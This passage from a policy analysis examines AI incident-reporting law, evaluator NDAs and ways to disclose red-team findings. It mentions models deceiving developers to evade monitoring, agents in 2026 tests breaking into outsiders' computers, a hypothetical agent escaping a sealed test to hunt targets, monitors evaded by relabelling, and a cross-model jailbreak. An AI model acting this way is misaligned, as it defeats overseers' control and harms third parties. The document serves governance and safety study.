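| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Usually a national authority, within 2 to 15 days | No general duty to publish reports | Applies since August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
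| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European AI Office | No general duty to publish reports | In force |

Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53. Two require a death or injury, either because an outsider accessed a model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York first planned to use its own definition, based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, but adopted California's in the final version.

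Thieves could therefore copy a leading model's weights without creating a duty to report under SB 53, if nobody got hurt. The break-ins during the 2026 tests also caused no known injuries, so only the deception category could have covered them. That category fits poorly, at least in the Irregular cases, because the models usually treated the strangers' computers they attacked as part of the exercise.

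The EU's definition is broader in some ways, since it includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights. But it mainly covers harm that has happened, and leaves out near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that reports go to the AI Office rather than a national authority when the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it.

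None of these laws requires an outside evaluator or red teamer to report anything. A contractor's finding matters under them only if it reveals an incident that the company must report. Suppose an evaluator reads a developer's logs and sees that a model lied to its monitors during ordinary work. Once told, the developer may have 15 days to report the lie to California. SB 53 explicitly excludes the same lie if the model told it in a test designed to provoke lying. The invented spreadsheet trick wouldn't be a reportable incident in California or Europe, because finding a working jailbreak doesn't itself harm anyone.

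SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so a contractor could do so directly. But the law doesn't release contractors from their NDAs, and its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees.

SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. It also exempts the summaries that large developers must send the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the law covers so few companies and sets such a high threshold, the first summary could easily contain no incidents, and readers would need to remember how much the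 definition of an incident leaves out.

Congress may eventually add federal rules. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

### How a steady total can hide a growing danger

Suppose a later law also covers less serious incidents, and companies file 100 reports in each of its first two years. The numbers in this example are invented.

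| Type of incident | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gave harmful advice | 64 | 45 |
| A product disclosed private data | 32 | 31 |
| An agent entered an outside system without permission | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

An office that published only the total would report no change, although break-ins by agents had risen sixfold. Publishing the categories would reveal the rise, but small numbers can identify companies, so statistical offices often withhold them. If the office left out the 4 break-ins in the first year, readers could recover the number by subtracting 64 and 32 from 100. To keep it secret, the office would have to hide another number or merge two rows. Merging data disclosures with break-ins would give 36 in the first year and 55 in the second. Readers would see the increase, but most would probably attribute it to data leaks.

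The rise from 4 to 24 could mislead. If companies ran ten times as many agents in the second year, each agent was less likely to break in than the year before. As in aviation, the office would need to count agents as well as break-ins to work out a rate. And if companies got better at noticing break-ins, the figures would rise even with no change in how agents behaved, as Medtronic's figures did when its exemption ended.

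The full table doesn't show how the agents got out. It would look the same whether 20 of the 24 break-ins came from one supplier's badly configured test or all 24 had different causes. In the first case, a phone call to that supplier could prevent most of the next year's break-ins, while in the second, every developer would have much more work to do.

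## Which arrangement suits which AI finding?

Each way of sharing findings has a drawback, which matters more for some findings than for others. A developer can't learn what to fix from a yearly count of break-ins, while a full account of one break-in may reveal whose model did it. The table compares four arrangements from other industries with a fifth, standard publication clauses, which would change the NDA itself.

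| | Coordinated disclosure | Anonymous incident sharing | Aggregate reports | Register of evaluations | Standard publication clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | A finder who is free to publish | The companies, and a host they trust | Organisations that hold many cases | Evaluator and developer, before testing starts | The developer, when it signs |
| What detail survives | Nearly all of it, after a delay | The hazard, often without its cause | Totals and categories | The plan, but not what testers found | All but what the contract lets the client remove |
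| How fast it works | Days for a notice, 45 to 120 days for details | Days for an urgent warning | Usually a year | Days for an entry, months for a result | Weeks, if the clause sets a deadline |
| Is silence visible? | Yes, if someone lists open reports | No | Only if readers know who took part | Yes | Partly, if the evaluator can describe what is missing |
| With few companies | Works well | Readers can often guess the source | Small numbers can identify a company | Works well | Works well |
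| With dangerous details | Delay helps only if someone can fix the flaw | The host can limit who sees them | Leaves them out | Leaves them out | The client can remove them |

When an outsider holds the finding, the other four arrangements depend on what the contract allows. A red teamer whose NDA covers every communication can't start coordinated disclosure or write to an anonymous scheme, and an evaluator that must hide its client's name can't register the evaluation. A developer can usually share what it knows about its own models without asking anyone. The NDA matters most when the outsider wants to share a finding and the developer doesn't.

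### What a publication clause could contain

Under OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms, the evaluator could publish only what the company approved. A standard clause would instead let the evaluator publish everything except what the company had an accepted reason to remove.

Suppose an evaluator sends its report to the developer on 1 March. The contract gives the developer 14 days to mark passages for removal and lists the only acceptable reasons. The developer marks a customer's name, the wording of a jailbreak that still works, and the evaluator's statement that the developer's monitoring is inadequate. The evaluator removes the first two because the list covers them, but keeps the third because it is merely embarrassing. If the developer hasn't replied by 15 March, the evaluator can publish, though a responsible one would still leave out the jailbreak.

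The published report states how many passages are missing, the reason for each, and whether the conclusions depend on them. Removals also expire, so after 90 days the evaluator could publish the jailbreak's wording unless the developer showed that it still worked. A developer could abuse that exception by never fixing the flaw, so the evaluator would also need the right to tell the public from the start that an unfixed flaw exists and how old it is.

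The evaluator would also need permission to warn developers whose models have the same flaw, repeat a technique on models it gets elsewhere, talk to regulators, and publish the terms of the contract. Faults in public tests should not count as confidential information.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

Evaluators have already drafted some of these terms. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. The Forum is a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes two of the standard's conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.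 Disclosure is often enough to satisfy the standard. For example, if a rival of the developer owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator can still do the work as long as it discloses the stake.

The open letter of September 2026 asks more of developers. Its signatories want companies to limit the scope of NDAs and let evaluators release both findings and evidence. Companies could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board without management filtering what they say, and to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

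The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for a "time-limited redaction process" but doesn't set the time limit. The phrase could mean that the company must object quickly, that redactions must expire, or both. A company could also call almost any internal result "intellectual property". Someone other than the company would have to decide whether an interest was "critical".

The letter now has more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't commit any developer to its terms. Developers have accepted some of those terms in separate contracts.

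| Term | Who has it, on the terms announced so far |
|---|---|
| AEF-1 as a standard for reporting | METR, Transluce and SecureBio |
| No company veto over the report | METR at Anthropic, and OpenAI's four embedded assessors |
| Removal only in categories set in advance | METR at Anthropic |
| Right to describe the limits of the work | METR at Anthropic, Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Unredacted report to a board committee | Transluce at OpenAI |
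| Access close to that of the company's own risk staff | METR at Anthropic |
| Removals that expire | Nobody |
| Protection from retaliation | Nobody |

The better terms cover only a handful of organisations, and participants in OpenAI's biology bounty still sign much stricter ones.

### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

Even a good clause does not solve the problem METR had in November, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations suggest that evaluators could still publish something useful by trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and reporting the outcome.

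Suppose a developer claims that its monitors cover every AI agent its staff use. A researcher who can escape the monitors by changing a label has shown that the claim is false, and can say so publicly without explaining the method. The developer would struggle to argue that this finding was a trade secret.

However, the developer chooses the wording of its claims. An evaluator would have had to approve Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, even though the statement told readers little. The evaluator also needs to be free to say when a claim is true but uninformative.

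Cotra raises a more basic doubt, because companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. For now, Apollo's design probably works better for claims about procedures, such as which agents the monitors cover, than for claims about what a model would do if it had the chance. Apollo developed the principles for risks from what a model would do, and calls them a minimal starting point.

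Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy than Cotra does. They think many important details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret. Auditors would therefore see a great deal of private information and publish a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much checking the auditors did, with auditors relying less on the company's word at higher levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2 requires more private information and a look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do levels 3 and 4 in practice.

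A published level would help with reports like METR's in November. Readers still couldn't judge the missing evidence themselves, but they would know how thoroughly an auditor had judged it. They would also need to trust the auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

### A prompt that works on several companies' models

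Suppose an evaluator under contract to one developer finds the spreadsheet trick, and it works on models from three other developers too. Coordinated disclosure suits this finding, provided the contract lets the evaluator warn the other three.

The evaluator should send the prompt to all four developers and to a coordinator such as CERT/CC on the day it confirms the flaw. Within a week, the coordinator publishes a notice that names the developers, the type of safeguard that failed and a date for full disclosure. An attacker learns little from this notice because attackers probably already assume that the models have some weakness. After 45 days, the coordinator publishes how the trick works, how often it succeeded on each model before and after any fix, and any objections from the developers. The coordinator could wait longer if a developer had nearly finished a fix.

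If the trick makes a model help with a biological weapon, the prompt and the model's answers may need to stay private indefinitely. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for such cases. The AI Security Institute summarises them as maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of material such as hazardous datasets and jailbreaks. The coordinator could therefore still publish the success rates and the dates. A developer's customers would want to know if it took five months to block the trick when the others took a week, and they could learn this from the dates without seeing the prompt.

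### A near miss in an internal test

Suppose an agent in a test meant to be sealed off from the internet finds a working connection and starts looking for computers to attack. An engineer notices and stops the run before the agent reaches one. Only the developer knows about the incident, and it has little reason to tell the public.

Anonymous sharing is worth its drawbacks here, because the alternative is probably silence and no victim needs to know the company's name. The developer should warn its testing supplier the same day and an independent intermediary within a few days. The intermediary should tell every developer to check whether its sealed tests can reach the internet. It can publish that advice within a month, leaving out the date and any other details that could identify the source. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face gave other companies little more than this to use,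 but it prompted Anthropic's search.

At the end of the year, the intermediary should publish a count of near misses by type, including this case, alongside the number of test runs. The developer's name, the model and the logs can stay private. But an embedded evaluator should be able to read those logs and report publicly if the company had a near miss that it never shared.

If the agent had got into somebody's computer, the developer should have told the owner at once and then publicly identified itself. Classifying the event as a near miss because the agent did no damage would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

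The warnings and the count would not show which developers never reported anything, so the intermediary could also publish a yearly list of developers that had sent at least one report, without linking any of them to a case. A company missing from the list might have had no near misses, but if it ran millions of tests, people would reasonably ask how carefully it had looked for them.

### A fault in a widely used test

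An evaluator checks a biology test of 200 questions and finds that the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. If a developer treats a score of 92% as the sign of a dangerous ability, that model would not trigger the warning.

Secrecy protects very little when the finding is that a test's answer key contains errors. The evaluator should tell the people who maintain the test immediately, give them a week to check, and then publish the number of wrong answers and their effect on the scores. Developers that have published results from the test should correct them. A register would help find others who used the test but never published a score. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when an important one fails, so any finding that relied on the old answer key would lapse.

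The questions themselves may stay private, because a model could train on them if they leaked and then score well without having the ability.

A confidentiality dispute is more likely if the fault lies in the client's own setup. OpenAI explains that the software around a model, which it calls the harness, can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Suppose a client's harness cuts off long answers, which lowers the model's score by 12 points. The evaluator can publish the cause and the size of the drop without publishing the code, so that other developers can check their own harnesses for the same limit.

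Reports would expose such faults more often if they described how the testing was done. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes a checklist of six kinds of context: who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process, and how the evaluation was reviewed. The checklist would also make a good template for a register entry.

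### Harmful labelling instructions

A worker employed by a vendor rates answers from a health chatbot, with instructions to mark down any answer that tells the user to see a doctor. The worker has signed an NDA and doesn't know which company makes the chatbot.

None of the arrangements in the table handles this well. Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder knowing whom to tell, and a register of evaluations won't list ordinary rating work. The closest fit is an intermediary like NASA's, which protects the person who reports. Anonymity may work better for data workers than for developers, because hundreds of raters could have received the same instructions.

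The intermediary would ask other raters whether they had seen the instructions, then get the vendor to pass the report to its client, the developer. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a separate team rating medical referrals while each worker sees only part of the guidelines. The developer should have two weeks to explain or correct the instructions. If they are real and the chatbot is already on sale, the intermediary should then publish the harmful passage, the developer's name and its reply. If the developer corrects them before the chatbot reaches anyone, the intermediary need only count the case in a yearly total. The worker's identity and the rest of the guidelines can stay private in either case.

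A publication clause could help at the start of this process. Developers that require vendors to pass confidentiality duties down the contracting chain could also require that every NDA in the chain allow workers to report safety concerns to the intermediary. The vendor could still stop offering work to anyone who reported a concern, and a worker in Nairobi would struggle to enforce a contract between two American companies.

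### Would developers admit fewer evaluators?

A developer that gives up its veto takes a risk each time it lets an evaluator in, so it might invite fewer evaluators or show them less.

So far, looser terms have come with more access, not less. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in the same agreement that ruled out a veto, and OpenAI admitted four assessors on terms looser than its 2025 contracts. But both companies had just promised more openness after a series of embarrassing incidents, so the looser terms may not have caused the deeper access. OpenAI also gave up little control over Transluce's report, which can't include results from internal models. Both companies acted voluntarily and can change their minds. Nobody seems to have measured whether stricter publication duties reduce access.

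The best evidence on why developers restrict access is about security. Hurel and colleagues, whose project involved 39 experts, list seven risks, including theft of the model, leaked passwords and access that continues after the work ends. They propose remedies such as limiting how long access lasts and giving evaluators only the information they need. A developer worried about these risks can ask for such controls without demanding a say in the evaluators' conclusions.

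Evaluators would also have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms. A developer could still look for an evaluator who didn't, but it would have to explain to customers why none of the established ones would work with it.

### Would developers stop looking for problems?

A duty to publish could lead developers to avoid testing, which is the more serious danger because a developer that never runs a test has nothing to disclose. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the developer $8 million, but publicity about it would cost $10 million in lost sales. If the result stays private, the test is worth 20% of $8 million, or $1.6 million on average. If the developer has to publish, it loses a net $2 million whenever the test finds the flaw, or $400,000 per test on average, so it would do better not to run the test.

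These figures are invented, but some companies' lawyers have discouraged security assessments and written reports for a similar reason.

A rule that makes only bad results public therefore isn't enough. If the developer also had to tell the public that it had not run the test, and this cost it more than $400,000 in lost sales, testing would become the cheaper option again. A register could provide this information by listing the tests each developer is expected to arrange and showing which haven't been run. Brundage and colleagues suggest two further incentives. Governments could buy AI only from companies that accept audits, and could clarify how insurance covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask what a company had tested.

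Treating near misses leniently would also make developers less reluctant to look for problems. A developer that reported a near miss anonymously would lose few sales, and other companies would still get the warning.

### Could everyone comply on paper?

Bak-Coleman describes how an evaluator can complete the AEF-1 checklist accurately and still have a conflict of interest. One question asks whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered no in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own public disclosures, but the checklist question doesn't cover job talks. Another researcher had left OpenAI before joining METR and working on its *Frontier Risk Report*, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

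The ban on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could do the same and also ask about job offers. Apollo Research already excludes people from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

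The desire to be invited back is harder to deal with. Disclosing it wouldn't help much, since it applies to almost every evaluator.

Developers can also formally comply while withholding awkward findings as "intellectual property". Counting the passages each developer removes for this reason would make the practice easier to spot. If one company removed 40 passages and three others removed about five each from similar reports, readers would know which company to question. The comparison would be rough, because one report might contain more sensitive material than another, but it wouldn't reveal any of that material.

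### What needs a regulator?

Evaluators and developers could put better terms into their next contracts without a new law. A clause can end vetoes, set deadlines and let an evaluator warn other developers. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so it can't make a developer invite evaluators to test its systems, a second developer fix a shared flaw, or a vendor name its client.

It also can't guarantee the evaluator access to the next model. To reduce that pressure, someone other than the developer would have to choose or pay the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now either run safety evaluations themselves or select who does. (METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models are exceptions.) Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to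 Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one client, but the forum shouldn't choose who gets the money because it belongs to the industry.

Neither plan would give evaluators a legal right of access, and developers could stop paying. A law could require the largest developers to accept evaluators they did not choose, to register each evaluation, and to answer reports of shared flaws by a deadline. It could protect contractors and data workers who report a danger, even when the developer has broken no rule. It could also give the unredacted reports to a regulator, so that somebody with no stake in the company could judge whether the redactions were justified.

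Brundage and colleagues also want a body to check the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That power would deal with paper compliance better than a longer checklist would, because an auditor could lose its business for following the rules while ignoring their purpose.

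Regulation could also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company might pass a narrow compulsory audit and then cite it whenever someone raised a danger the audit hadn't covered. A law that required audits but let the contract determine what could be published would make this easier, because the company could advertise that it had passed while keeping the auditor's reservations confidential.
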